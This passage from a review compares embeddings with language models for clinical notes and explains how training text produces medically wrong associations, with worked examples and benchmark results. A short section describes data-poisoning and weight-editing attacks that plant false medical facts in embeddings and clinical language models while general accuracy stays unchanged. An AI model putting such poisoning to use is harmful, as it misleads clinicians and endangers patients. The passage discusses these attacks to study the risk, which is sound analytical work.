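| El Assadi and colleagues | General search (correct document first, %) | 56.0 | 64.5 |

Embedding-based systems won where they had many labeled examples. The two Michigan models were trained on about 150,000 and 95,000 notes, while GPT-4 was given only written instructions. The test notes also came from the same body of data the hospital had used to build its models, which may have given those models an advantage. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current language models would very likely do better.

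The language model's better result on treatment outcomes may also be overstated. Kondadadi and Ortega took the correct answers from two larger language models and kept only the cases on which both agreed. This removed about one case in six, probably the hardest, and may have favored the language model being tested. However, an expert checked a sample of 139 labels and confirmed them all.

The differences in cost and speed are clearer. El Assadi and colleagues paid $154 to run the best language model through their benchmark once, and 11 cents to run an embedding model of nearly equal overall quality. At Michigan, the local models processed about 2,000 notes in two minutes, while GPT-4 took four to six hours. Burns and colleagues estimate that moving the hospital's billing models to a commercial language model would cost $115,000 to $4.6 million a year in usage fees.

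Both ends of that range are debatable. Most of the higher figure comes from assuming that the hospital would submit each of 2,200 notes a day 1,000 times, once for every group of codes. A prompt that covered several groups would cost much less. The lower figure uses the price of a small model whose accuracy the researchers didn't test. Neither figure includes the staff and equipment that local models require, which smaller hospitals may be unable to afford.

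Kondadadi and Ortega also combined the two models. A BERT model classifies every text, and a second, very simple model estimates from BERT's uncertainty and the text's wording whether BERT has made a mistake. Only the doubtful texts go to the language model. The combination reached an F1 of 92.8% on side effects, with 7% of texts passed on, and 98.0% on treatment outcomes, with 17% passed on. Both scores were higher than those of either model alone, though the test sets had only 500 and 279 examples.

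### Which uses have passed to language models

Extracting facts from notes is the task moving fastest to language models, especially when the questions vary and there are few labeled examples. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, the best model answered yes-or-no questions about lung-disease notes with 97.5% accuracy, while three specialist physicians averaged 96.2%. Some of these models are small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters correctly answered 91.1% of questions about patients' records, compared with 45.4% for simple text matching.

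Results are weaker on broader tasks. In *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) had 46 models check 380 notes for 29 conditions, and the best F1 was about 72%. The newest of these models came out in early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about models on sale in late 2026.

Language models have not taken over outcome prediction to the same extent. *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction* describes the evidence as mixed, with language models sometimes less accurate and less fair than models a hospital has trained on its own data. KAMELEON suggests using a language model to interpret the notes and a conventional classifier to make the prediction.

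Embeddings remain the natural choice for finding similar patients, because comparing millions of stored vectors takes far less computation than running a language model on millions of pairs. They are also still used for high-volume classification with plenty of labels, as at Michigan, and where computing power is limited, as in Malaysia.

Privacy is another reason to use embeddings. *Federated Learning for ICD Classification with Lightweight Models and Pretrained Embeddings* (2025) describes a design for diagnosis coding in which hospitals convert notes to vectors before training a shared classifier. The paper describes the vectors as a second layer of protection because the exact text is difficult to recover from them. The embedding model can still be a privacy risk if its training text came from patients. Kaas-Hansen and colleagues did not release their Danish model because it contains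 sensitive information from the notes.

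## How training text produces medically wrong associations

Two words can appear in similar contexts for many reasons. They may be synonyms or opposites. One may name a disease and the other its cause, a symptom, a treatment or a second disease that often accompanies it. A hospital's template may also put both in the same field of a form. Cosine similarity reduces all of these relations to a single number, so a reader cannot tell from a value of 0.8 which one produced it. The closeness of two words is an ill-founded association if medical knowledge does not support it, or if it reflects only how the text was written or whom it describes.

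### One number for many relations

In published embeddings, a word's nearest neighbors often mix synonyms with words that mean something else. In GloVe, the nearest neighbors of "small" include synonyms ("tiny"), opposites ("large") and words that are neither ("very"), according to *Antonym-Synonym Classification Based on New Sub-space Embeddings* (2019). *Classification and analysis of a large collection of in vivo bioassay descriptions* describes word2vec vectors, trained on descriptions of animal drug tests, that place "antihyperglycemic activity" close to its synonym "hypoglycemic activity" but also place "heart rate" close to "arterial pressure", a different measurement taken in the same kind of test. When Siegersma and colleagues looked up "beta-blocker" in their vectors from Dutch hospital notes, the results included diltiazem, which belongs to another group of drugs. This did not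 harm their study because they analyzed the drug named in the note, not the search word.

Opposites can even end up closer together than synonyms, as an example with invented counts shows. Hypoglycemia is too little sugar in the blood, and hyperglycemia is too much. The lay phrase for hypoglycemia, "low blood sugar", is treated here as one word by the software. The table shows how often each term occurs near five other words. Dextrose is a sugar that raises blood glucose, and ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of acid, usually from a lack of insulin.

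| | glucose | insulin | diabetes | dextrose | ketoacidosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hypoglycemia | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| hyperglycemia | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| low blood sugar | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Taking each row as a vector, the cosine similarity of the two opposites is

$$\frac{8\cdot 8+6\cdot 7+5\cdot 6+4\cdot 0+0\cdot 4}{\sqrt{141}\,\sqrt{165}}=\frac{136}{152.5}\approx 0.89$$

and that of the two synonyms is

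$$\frac{8\cdot 2+6\cdot 0+5\cdot 1+4\cdot 4+0\cdot 0}{\sqrt{141}\,\sqrt{21}}=\frac{37}{54.4}\approx 0.68$$

The opposites' dot product comes entirely from the first three columns. Dextrose and ketoacidosis, the two contexts that distinguish a patient who needs sugar from one who must not have it, only make the vectors longer. Without those two columns the similarity would be almost exactly 1, so the most important clinical difference lowers it by only about 0.11. The synonyms' similarity drops by 0.32 because people who write "low blood sugar" mention insulin and diabetes less often. A program that picked the nearest neighbor of "hypoglycemia" as a synonym would therefore pick "hyperglycemia".

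Real training compares the counts with those expected by chance, so the actual figures would differ. Both clinical terms still occur near "glucose" and "insulin" far more often than expected by chance, so their vectors end up close together.

Two terms can have similar embeddings without occurring in the same note. *Semantic Analysis of SNOMED CT Concept Co-occurrences in Clinical Documentation using MIMIC-IV* (2025) compares how often pairs of medical concepts occur together with how similar their embeddings are, and finds only a weak relationship. Many pairs with very similar embeddings rarely occurred together. The paper takes this as a sign that embeddings capture hidden clinical associations. Some embeddings probably do, but terms that can replace each other in a sentence, including opposites, would produce the same pattern.

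### Opposites

Opposites share contexts because either word can fill the same place in a sentence. For example, a potassium level can be high or low, and a tumor can be benign or malignant. *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* (2016) attributes the difficulty of distinguishing antonyms from synonyms in word embeddings to this "interchangeable substitution".

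Chen, He and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating semantic relations in neural word embeddings*, measured which kinds of related terms end up close together in vectors trained on 322,339 health-related Wikipedia articles. They looked up the five nearest neighbors of each of 22,271 terms and compared them with WordNet, a database of relations between English words. Terms with a known antonym had it among their neighbors about as often as terms with known synonyms had at least one synonym. Terms usually have several synonyms but only one antonym, and when the researchers adjusted for this, antonyms were more likely than synonyms to appear. Pairs with a medical relation, such as a drug and a disease it may treat, were seldom among each other's nearest neighbors. The antonyms came from a general dictionary, so the study doesn't show how often the vectors confuse clinical terms in particular.

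FastText's word fragments can make matters worse: "hypoglycemia" shares nine of its twelve three-letter fragments with "hyperglycemia".

Contextual models still have this problem when programs compare their vectors by cosine similarity, but less so when a trained classifier uses the vectors. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) tested three language models on everyday English word pairs. In most layers of GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, cosine similarity was nearly the same for pairs of synonyms and pairs of opposites. Diera and Scherp then put each pair into a short sentence and trained a simple classifier to identify the relation from the model's internal vector for that sentence. With Llama 3.1, the classifier recognized 91% of opposites on average across layers and 98% at the best layer. With GPT-2, it recognized 68% on average and 73% at the best layer.

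The vectors therefore contain the information, but cosine similarity doesn't reveal it, so a search program that relies on cosine similarity gains little. The classifier also had the advantage of a vector computed from both words at once, whereas a search program computes query and document vectors separately.

Embeddings of whole sentences have a similar weakness. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) describes a test in which researchers replaced one word of a sentence with its opposite or added a negation. In every model, the vectors changed less than the researchers expected, perhaps because the other words stayed the same. Contrastive training does not seem to solve the problem, according to research reviewed in *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026).

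One remedy is counter-fitting, which adjusts trained word vectors so that synonyms are closer together and opposites are further apart. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) points out that this method depends on existing lists of both, so someone must already have recorded that two words are opposites.

### Rare and missing words

A rare word's vector depends on a handful of contexts, rather than the thousands available for a common word. *Improving medical term embeddings using UMLS Metathesaurus* reports, for example, that the nearest neighbors of "heart attack" included "blockage" and "heart muscle" when skip-gram vectors were trained on 47,423 clinical summaries, but included "scheduling" and "cell phone" when they were trained on only 1,000.

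To avoid such unreliable vectors, developers usually drop words that occur fewer than a set number of times, which can leave many words without vectors. In *Word Embedding for the French Natural Language in Health Care*, Dynomant, Lelong and colleagues (2019) trained vectors on 641,279 documents from Rouen University Hospital and set the minimum at 20 occurrences. Only about one in seven of the 355,597 distinct words got a vector. Nearly half of the distinct words occurred just once. Most of those were misspellings, but some were names of genes and proteins.

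The researchers then tried to test the vectors on 625 pairs of medical terms, translated from a standard English test, but could not score 452 (72%) because at least one word in each pair had no vector. Most of the missing words were generic drug names. Doctors at Rouen tend to write trade names, such as Esperal for disulfiram, a drug for alcohol dependence. They also write "HTA" for *hypertension artérielle* (high blood pressure) and "angor" for *angine de poitrine* (angina). A program that took its terms from an official drug list might therefore find no vector for a drug that the hospital used regularly.

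About 26% of the distinct words in the hospital's documents did not appear in 1.25 million abstracts of French scientific articles, so journal text would not have filled the gaps. When Dynomant and colleagues trained on abstracts first and then on hospital documents, two of their test scores stayed the same and a third fell from five correct answers out of six to three. Six questions are too few to show that the abstracts did harm.

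Misspellings that are frequent enough to get vectors still cause trouble, because they take up places among a word's nearest neighbors. *MedLexSp*'s developers looked for new entries for their Spanish medical dictionary among the 50 nearest neighbors of 20 medical words. About 70% of the neighbors were missing from the dictionary, but most of these were errors such as "covd-19" or words with hashtags. The training texts included a lot of web content, so the share of errors may be lower in hospital notes.

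Contextual models remove the problem of missing words, since they split an unfamiliar word into pieces that have vectors. They only reduce the problem of rare words, because the pieces may carry little of the word's meaning. FastText has the same limitation. In the Rouen vectors, it grouped words partly by length and spelling. Similar spelling is a poor guide to what a drug does. For example, hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, shares six of its eleven three-letter fragments with hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure. With enough text, a model will separate the two by their contexts, but a new or seldom-used drug may not appear often enough for this.

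### Words with several senses

A static embedding combines all the senses of a word in proportion to how often each occurs. For the abbreviation "MR" and any context word *c*, the counts simply add up:

$$\#(\text{MR},c)=\#(\text{MR}_{\text{modified release}},c)+\#(\text{MR}_{\text{mitral regurgitation}},c)$$

A static word embedding gives the abbreviation "MR" a single vector, whether it means "modified release" or "mitral regurgitation", a leaking heart valve. If 900 of 1,000 occurrences in the training text mean "modified release", the vector mostly reflects descriptions of drugs and misrepresents the 100 occurrences that refer to the heart condition.

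Concept embeddings should avoid mixing a term's meanings by giving each its own vector, but they succeed only if the software can identify which meaning each occurrence has. Newman-Griffis and Fosler-Lussier (2019), in *Writing habits and telltale neighbors*, trained concept vectors on MIMIC-III with a method that treats every occurrence of a term as evidence for each concept the term can stand for. In radiology reports, the concept "mental state" ended up close to the state of Mississippi, and "Cigars" ended up close to "CIGAR string", a notation from genetics.

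In the vectors from one set of nursing notes, two of the five nearest neighbors of "diabetes mellitus" were blood-group-like codes called "A1 immunologic symbol" and "A2 immunologic symbol". Obstetricians label diabetes in pregnancy A1 if diet controls it and A2 if it needs medication, so the software had probably matched these labels to the wrong codes, even though their association with diabetes was medically sound.

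Contextual models reduce this problem considerably because they give "MR" different vectors in "metformin MR 500 mg" and "moderate MR on echo". They can do little when a user types "MR" alone into a search box or when a note is just a list of abbreviations.

### Differences between types of note

A word can also keep the same meaning but appear near different words in different kinds of text. Siegersma and colleagues found "red" close to "itching" and "swollen" in their medical vectors, but would expect it to be close to other colors in vectors trained on general text. The specialized usage is helpful here, but wording patterns particular to one kind of document can also be misleading.

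Newman-Griffis and Fosler-Lussier trained separate concept vectors for 15 types of note. In discharge summaries, the neighbors of "mental state" included "confusion" and "coherent", but in heart ultrasound reports they included "organ donor". The ultrasound reports have a field for the reason for the scan, which was altered mental status for some patients and assessment as an organ donor for others. The two phrases did not occur together, but they filled the same field, surrounded by the same standard wording, so their vectors became extremely similar. In radiology reports, "mental state" ended up close to hypothermia because a similar field gave one problem or the other for elderly patients.

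The study also measured how much a concept's nearest neighbors depend on chance. The researchers trained the vectors for each type of note ten times on the same text, changing only the random starting values. They considered a concept reliable if, on average, at least half of its five nearest neighbors were the same from one run to another. In discharge summaries, 1,599 of 6,381 concepts were reliable. In the main set of nursing notes, which had more than 220,000 documents, only 2 of 4,912 were. The amount of text explained almost none of the variation between note types. Even the reliable concepts had quite different neighbors in different types of note. The overlap between types was usually 30 to 60 percentage points lower than the overlap between runs on the same type.

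A single surprising neighbor is weak evidence about the training text because it may disappear when the developers retrain the embeddings. The "organ donor" result is stronger evidence because the researchers averaged over all ten runs and found the field that explained it.

Contextual models reduce the problem when the surrounding sentence shows how a word is being used. They probably do little to reduce the effect of templates, because the template's wording is part of the context they learn from.

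### Copied text

*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) examined 104 million notes and found that 50.1% of their 33 billion words duplicated earlier documentation. The share varies by type of note. *Estimating Redundancy in Clinical Text* (2021) puts it at 97–98% for one type of admission note in MIMIC and 0.12% for one type of nursing report.

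Copying clinical notes distorts the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between words when some notes are copied more than others, because this gives more weight to patients with long stays and to staff who copy a lot. Copying every note the same number of times would not change any PMI value. If all the counts double, the numerator and the denominator of the PMI ratio both grow fourfold.

Cohen, Elhadad and Elhadad (2013), in *Redundancy in electronic health record corpora*, measured how copied notes distort word associations in the records of 1,247 kidney patients at a New York hospital. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI) to find strongly associated word pairs, first in all 8,557 notes and then in only the last note for each patient. In the full set, 36% of the pairs came from three patients or fewer, compared with 1% in the last-note set. The signature "John Doe NP" (nurse practitioner)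 appeared in a note with five copies, which was enough to give "Doe" and "NP" a PMI of 10.2. Of the 20 highest-ranked pairs in the full set, 17 each came from a single chain of copied notes.

Cohen and colleagues did not train embeddings, but skip-gram vectors approximate PMI, so similar errors are likely. Copying text between notes also makes a minimum word count less protective. At Rouen's threshold of 20, a misspelling in one note would get its own vector if staff copied it into 19 more.

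Removing near-identical notes helps. A program that did this by comparing samples of text from each note reduced the share of pairs that came from three patients or fewer from 36% to 6%. It kept 3,970 of the 8,557 notes, three times as many as would remain if only each patient's last note were kept.

Contextual models seem less sensitive to copying, although the evidence is limited. In *Clinical Text Deduplication Practices for Efficient Pretraining and Improved Clinical Tasks*, Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2023) removed repeated sentences from about four million intensive-care notes, shortening the text by 41%. Models trained further on the shorter text classified patients' smoking status at least as well as those trained on the full text, so for this task the copies mainly wasted computing time. But the test set had only 104 notes, and smoking status is usually stated in plain words, so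 the result is weak evidence about rarer facts.

Software that writes records may add to the copying. *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) describes a 3,697-character record in which a language model had extracted one fact, "COVID-19", and 72% of the characters were copied from the source text. Anyone who trains embeddings on such records without cleaning them will count the same passage again for every fact the model extracts.

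### Changes over time

Vectors represent usage in the years when the training text was written. A word that did not yet exist, such as "covid", has no vector. Changes in the meaning of an existing word are harder to notice. In 2016, for example, an international task force redefined sepsis as life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to infection, and dropped the category of "severe sepsis". The MIMIC-III notes predate the change and use the older, broader definition, so vectors trained on them associate "sepsis" with milder cases than doctors now use the word for.

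Changes in treatment also produce wrong associations. In vectors trained on older text, a drug that has since become standard for a disease will be far from that disease, and a drug that doctors have since abandoned will still be close to it. Combining notes from many years gives an average that may not match practice in any one year.

Contextual models can use new information in a sentence, such as a note explaining why a doctor stopped a drug, but if their training text is old, their vectors still reflect earlier usage. Developers can correct this only by retraining on recent text, which for hospital notes requires getting new permissions and removing names again.

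### Association and cause

Side effects are the clearest example of why closeness between two terms in an embedding is not evidence that one causes the other. A drug and a symptom may occur together in the training text because the drug causes the symptom, because the drug treats it, because the symptom comes from the disease for which the patient takes the drug, or because a doctor recorded that the symptom was absent.

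The phrases "headache after ibuprofen" and "ibuprofen for headache" are both medically plausible, since painkillers relieve headaches but can cause them if taken too often. Skip-gram forms the pair headache–ibuprofen from both phrases. The only words that distinguish them, "after" and "for", are so common that the software discards most of their occurrences. PMI and cosine similarity also give the same value whichever word comes first, so they can't distinguish "A causes B" from "B causes A".

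*Systematic analysis of hepatotoxicity*, a study of liver damage from drugs, trained word2vec on PubMed abstracts that named both a drug and a disease, and obtained vectors for about 50,000 compounds and 15,000 diseases. A report that a drug injured the liver and a report that it helped patients with liver disease both move the drug's vector closer to the vector for liver disease. The vectors can suggest which drugs to investigate, but someone has to read the reports to find out whether a drug harmed or helped patients.

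Many sentences mention two terms together without asserting a relation between them. *Automatic extraction of gene-disease associations from literature using joint ensemble learning* (Bhasuran and Natarajan, 2018) uses a collection of 5,330 sentences that each mention a gene and a disease, of which 2,529 (47%) are annotated as negative. Training word vectors on these sentences would treat all of them, including the negative ones, as evidence that the gene and the disease are associated.

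Even a program that understood every sentence would face a further problem, because patients who take a drug differ from those who don't. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 have heart failure. Of these, 800 take furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid. Swollen ankles appear in the notes of half the heart-failure patients, whether or not they take the drug, and in the notes of 2% of everyone else:

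| Patients | Number | With swollen ankles |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure, taking furosemide | 800 | 400 |
| Heart failure, not taking furosemide | 200 | 100 |
| No heart failure, not taking furosemide | 9,000 | 180 |

Of 10,000 patients, 800 take furosemide and 680 have swollen ankles. If the two were unrelated, about 54 patients (800 × 680 / 10,000) would have both. The actual number is 400, more than seven times as many, which gives a PMI of about 2. But heart failure accounts for the whole association, since among patients with the disease, swelling is equally common with and without the drug.

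This is the indication bias that also affected the Danish search for side effects. Distinguishing such links from real side effects requires information that word vectors lack, especially the order of events and a comparison with similar patients who did not take the drug.

Contextual models reduce the first part of the problem, since they can learn from labeled examples to distinguish "after" from "for". They still have difficulty with the direction of a relation. Diera and Scherp tested whether their classifier could still tell a broader term from a narrower one when the two words swapped places. On pairs that began with the narrower relation, its best accuracy with Llama 3.1 fell from 89% to 65%. No language model removes the second part, because even a correctly interpreted note records what a clinician observed or believed, and the clinician may be wrong about the cause.

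### Deliberately altered training text

The errors described so far arise by accident, but someone who can change the training text can also create them on purpose. Schuster, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Humpty Dumpty*, showed this for static embeddings trained on Wikipedia and Twitter. By adding text, they moved chosen words closer to or further from others, which changed the output of programs that used the vectors. A search engine for résumés put a chosen résumé first, a name finder missed certain companies, and a translation program gave the wrong word. Screening the text for implausible sentences did not stop the attack, even when the filter was strict enough to discard most of the genuine text.

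The study involved no medical text, so it doesn't show how easily someone could move a drug's embedding closer to a disease's. The mechanism is the same, however, and the risk depends largely on who can add to the training text. Outsiders can't normally write in hospital notes, but many medical models also learn from public sources. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* examines this concern for clinical language models in a case study on breast cancer.

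The danger remains with contextual models. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports a related experiment in which researchers changed a model directly instead of changing its training text. They inserted false medical facts by altering 1.1% of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and confirmed the effect on a set of 1,025 such facts. The model performed just as well on other biomedical tasks, so a hospital that checked only its general accuracy would not have noticed the change.

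## How well embeddings represent medical relations, and what medical terminologies add

Intrinsic evaluation tests the vectors themselves, without running the classifier or search program that will use them. Researchers check whether terms that medical knowledge connects are close together and whether unconnected terms are far apart. The right answers come from clinicians' ratings, from relations listed in a medical terminology, or from analogies built out of those relations. (Whether vectors that pass such tests also make better classifiers is a separate question.)

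Most medical tests of this kind date from 2017 to 2020 and cover static vectors and early contextual models. They are a poor guide to current models, but they show in detail which relations can be represented by closeness between vectors.

### Agreement with clinicians' ratings

In a rating test, clinicians score pairs of medical terms for how alike or how closely connected they are. Researchers then compare the scores with the cosine similarities of the same pairs. The usual measure is Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the pairs. If no two pairs are tied, it is

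$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_{i} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of pairs and dᵢ is the difference between a pair's rank in the clinicians' list and its rank by cosine similarity. The result is 1 if the two orders are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose a list has four pairs, and clinicians rank "hypoglycemia–low blood sugar" first and "hypoglycemia–hyperglycemia" second. If the vectors reverse these two and rank the others correctly, the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. In a list of 566 pairs, the same mistake would lower ρ by less than one ten-millionth. A high correlation means the vectors are right on the whole, but it can't rule out a serious confusion between two terms.

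Two studies from Babylon Health, a British digital-health company, compared many sets of vectors on such lists. *Can Embeddings Adequately Represent Medical Terminology?* (Schulz and Juric, 2020) used existing lists. *Biomedical Concept Relatedness* (Schulz, Levy-Kramer and colleagues, 2020) introduced a much longer one, EHR-RelB, and tested 13 sets of biomedical word vectors on it. The table shows the best correlation any of those 13 sets reached on each list. Medical coders are staff who assign billing and diagnosis codes to records.

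| List | Pairs | Raters | Terms of several words | Best correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMayoSRS | 29 | 9 coders, 3 physicians | 47% | 0.85 |
| MayoSRS | 101 | 13 coders | 44% | 0.57 |
| UMNSRS, similarity | 566 | 4 medical residents | 2% | 0.66 |
| UMNSRS, relatedness | 587 | 4 medical residents | 2% | 0.59 |
| EHR-RelB | 3,630 | 3 doctors per pair | 89% | 0.49 |

The highest score comes from the shortest list, so it is the least reliable. With 29 pairs, a measured correlation of 0.80 is compatible with a true value between about 0.61 and 0.90. Schulz and Juric found no significant differences among the biomedical vectors on the two shortest lists they used, and few between biomedical and general-purpose word vectors, even where the correlations differed by 0.2. Some of the vectors that did best on the shortest lists were among the weaker biomedical ones on the list of 566 pairs.

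The 29 pairs are also unusually easy to agree on. Thirteen coders first rated 120 pairs and agreed poorly. The list's creators kept the 29 pairs with the least disagreement and asked a new group to rate them. Raters for the UMNSRS lists had four seconds per pair and no definition of the scale.

EHR-RelB avoids some of these problems. Schulz and colleagues used family doctors' records covering 5% of the UK population and paired the symptoms, diagnoses and complaints in each patient's record. Most pairs in a random sample were unrelated, so they chose the pairs that occurred together most often and limited how often any one concept could appear. Doctors rated each pair from 0 (nothing in common) to 3 (the two always occur together, or one cannot happen without the other).

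Even with a defined scale, the doctors agreed only moderately. When the researchers compared each doctor's ratings with the average of the other doctors', the highest correlation was 0.70. That is a more realistic upper limit for a program than a perfect correlation of 1, but the best vectors reached only 0.49. Dropping the pairs on which three doctors gave three different scores barely changed the results, so disagreement among the doctors doesn't explain the shortfall.

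Schulz and colleagues suspect that the many multi-word terms lower the scores. A static embedding has no vector for "alcoholic liver disease" as a whole, so a program usually averages the vectors of the three words. The best vectors scored only 0.41 with averaging. They reached 0.49 with fuzzy Jaccard similarity, which compares the two terms' sets of words without averaging each one.

EHR-RelB contains no drugs, so researchers can't use it to test whether vectors link drugs to the right diseases. It also covers few rare combinations, because its pairs are ones that doctors often record for the same patient.

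Another difficulty is that some lists measure how similar two terms are, while others measure how related they are. Alcohol abuse and liver failure are closely related, since one can cause the other, but they are not similar. Researchers often test the same vectors on both kinds of list and treat a high score on either as a sign of quality. Related terms are useful to a doctor searching a record, but they are errors when a program is meant to replace a term with a synonym. A drug should score high for relatedness with both the disease it treats and the side effects it causes, so a relatedness test does not penalize vectors that cannot distinguish treatment from harm.

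### Recovering relations listed in a terminology

A terminology can supply far more test pairs than a group of clinicians can, and it records how each pair is related. The 2018 study by Chen and colleagues used such records and found opposites among a term's nearest neighbors about as often as synonyms.

Terms with synonyms had an average of 4.3, while terms with opposites had an average of only 1.4. To adjust for this, the researchers gave a term one point if any related term was among its neighbors, then divided that point by the number of related terms, up to a maximum of five. As defined, this adjustment overcorrects, because a term with four synonyms gets a quarter of a point even if all four are among its neighbors, while a term with one opposite gets a full point if that opposite is among them. The adjusted result, in which opposites scored higher, is therefore less convincing than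 the plain count.

For medical relations, the study used 1,295 pairs of single-word terms from the UMLS. They covered six relations:

- a drug and a disease it may treat (naproxen, inflammation)
- a disease and its cause (asbestosis, asbestos)
- a disease and the part of the body it affects (rickets, cartilage)
- a procedure and its site (splenectomy, spleen)
- a disease and the type of abnormality (enteritis, inflammation)
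- a product and its ingredient (dressing, foam)

Lists of nearest neighbors rarely include a drug's uses or a disease's causes, so they are a poor place to look for either. This is not necessarily a fault, because the closest terms to a drug should arguably be other drugs. Training on health-related Wikipedia articles instead of randomly chosen ones clearly improved results for causes, procedure sites and ingredients, but it made little difference for affected body parts and worsened results for types of abnormality.

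Schulz and Juric tested only whether vectors can be used to identify terms with the same meaning, but on a much larger scale. They took matching pairs from the synonyms in SNOMED CT, which then had 349,548 concepts, and from concepts that its editors had retired and linked to a replacement. Terms without such a link served as non-matching pairs. The largest resulting set had 726,158 pairs.

Synonyms can often be recognized by their similar spelling, so the researchers controlled for it. They measured the difference in spelling by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one term into the other. They put matching pairs with a small distance, such as "sacrum sprain" and "sacral sprain", in an easy set, and pairs such as "malaria" and "paludism", an old name for the same disease, in a hard set. For the non-matching pairs, they paired each term with the most similarly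 spelled term that had a different meaning. In the main hard set, matching terms differed by about 20 letters on average and non-matching terms by only 8, so a program that relied on spelling would get most pairs wrong.

Half the pairs in each set matched, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best of 23 embeddings classified 75% to 83% of easy pairs correctly, depending on the set, but only 56% to 64% of hard ones. BERT, used without further training, did little better than guessing on the hard sets. These figures slightly overstate accuracy, because the researchers chose the similarity cutoff that gave each embedding its highest score. Errors in the labels can't account for the poor results, since three doctors checked 1,200 pairs and agreed with at least 86% of the labels in every set.

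Schulz and Juric concluded that embeddings could not adequately represent medical terminology. That conclusion is fair for the hard pairs of terms, but they made those pairs difficult on purpose. When they chose the non-matching terms at random, all the medical word vectors scored high. The vectors could distinguish a disease from an unrelated one, and failed mostly when the spelling of the terms was misleading.

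In a smaller experiment, the same researchers tested whether diagnostic procedures are closer to therapeutic procedures than to organisms such as bacteria. ELMo (a contextual model slightly older than BERT) trained on PubMed made the fewest errors, getting 5.6% of comparisons wrong. The vectors that had done best on the hard synonyms got 13.9% wrong. An embedding that recognizes synonyms well can therefore be worse than others at separating broad categories, so a single score does not measure both abilities.

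### Solving analogies by vector arithmetic

An analogy test checks whether a relation corresponds to a consistent direction between vectors. One of the questions that Chen and colleagues used is "atropine is to uveitis as rifampin is to what?" Atropine treats uveitis, an inflammation inside the eye, and rifampin treats tuberculosis. If the step from a drug to its disease is roughly the same for every drug, then adding that step to "rifampin" should lead to "tuberculosis". With **a**, **b** and **c** as the vectors of the three given terms, the program picks the term whose vector **x** maximizes

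$$\cos(\mathbf{x},\ \mathbf{b}-\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{c})$$

Suppose the vectors have only three numbers, with these invented values:

| Term | Vector |
|---|---|
| atropine (**a**) | (3, 0, 2) |
| uveitis (**b**) | (3, 1, 0) |
| rifampin (**c**) | (0, 3, 2) |
| tuberculosis | (1, 4, 0) |
| leprosy | (2, 4, 0) |

The step from atropine to uveitis is (0, 1, −2). Adding it to rifampin gives (0, 4, 0), whose cosine similarity is 0.97 with tuberculosis, 0.89 with leprosy and 0.83 with rifampin itself. The program returns the correct answer, tuberculosis. In real vectors the step is often so short that the result stays closest to one of the three given terms, so the usual scoring excludes them from the possible answers.

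*Insights into Analogy Completion from the Biomedical Domain* (Newman-Griffis, Lai and Fosler-Lussier, 2017) identifies three faulty assumptions in standard analogy tests. The first is that each question has only one correct answer. Rifampin treats several diseases, including leprosy, so a program that answered "leprosy" when the test expected another of them would be medically right but marked wrong. The second is that both pairs are related in exactly the same ways. "Brother is to sister as husband is to wife" is meant to test male and female counterparts, but husband and wife are also married to each other, which affects the difference between their vectors. The third is that the example makes the relation clear. In "apricot is to stone as trumpet is to mouthpiece", the apricot example doesn't show which part of a trumpet is wanted.

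To build a better test, the researchers took 25 relations from the UMLS and selected 50 pairs for each. Combining every pair with every other pair of the same relation gave 2,450 analogies per relation and 61,250 in total. About a quarter of the analogies had more than one correct answer, and one version of the scoring accepted any correct answer.

The five sets of vectors averaged only 10% to 12% accuracy, and accepting several answers raised the average by at most one percentage point. A random guess among some 230,000 candidate phrases would almost never be right, so the vectors contained some information about the relations. Accuracy varied widely, exceeding 50% for some relations, such as a drug and its salt form, and falling below 5% for others, such as a part of the body and the larger structure it belongs to. Shared wording probably accounts for part of the success, because a drug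 and its salt often have a word in common, as "mianserin" and "mianserin hydrochloride" do, and the program averaged the word vectors of each phrase.

One analogy question was "sodium acetylsalicylate is to aspirin as intravenous immunoglobulins are to what?" The correct answer was "immunoglobulin G", but the program's top guesses were "aspirin prophylaxis", "aspirin", "aspirin antiplatelet" and "low-dose aspirin", because the vector for "aspirin" outweighed the vector for "intravenous immunoglobulins" in the arithmetic.

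The 25 relations did not include treatment. Chen and colleagues included treatment among more than 33,000 medical analogies, and also found much lower accuracy on medical questions than on general ones, such as countries and their capitals. Neither study supports using vector arithmetic to find out what a drug treats.

### A benchmark for whole texts

Text embeddings need different tests, because search programs compare sentences and documents. In 2025, Khodadad and colleagues released a benchmark of 51 medical tasks along with their model MedTE. It has 15 classification tasks and 12 each of clustering, pair matching and search. In clustering, software sorts texts into groups by their vectors alone, and the score measures how well the groups match the true categories. All scores run from 0 to 1.

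| Model | Classification | Clustering | Matching pairs | Search | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedTE | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| MedEmbed | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| GTE | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Clinical BERT | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

Clinical BERT performs moderately worse in classification, where a second model can learn which parts of the vector matter, and much worse in clustering and search, which rely directly on distances between vectors.

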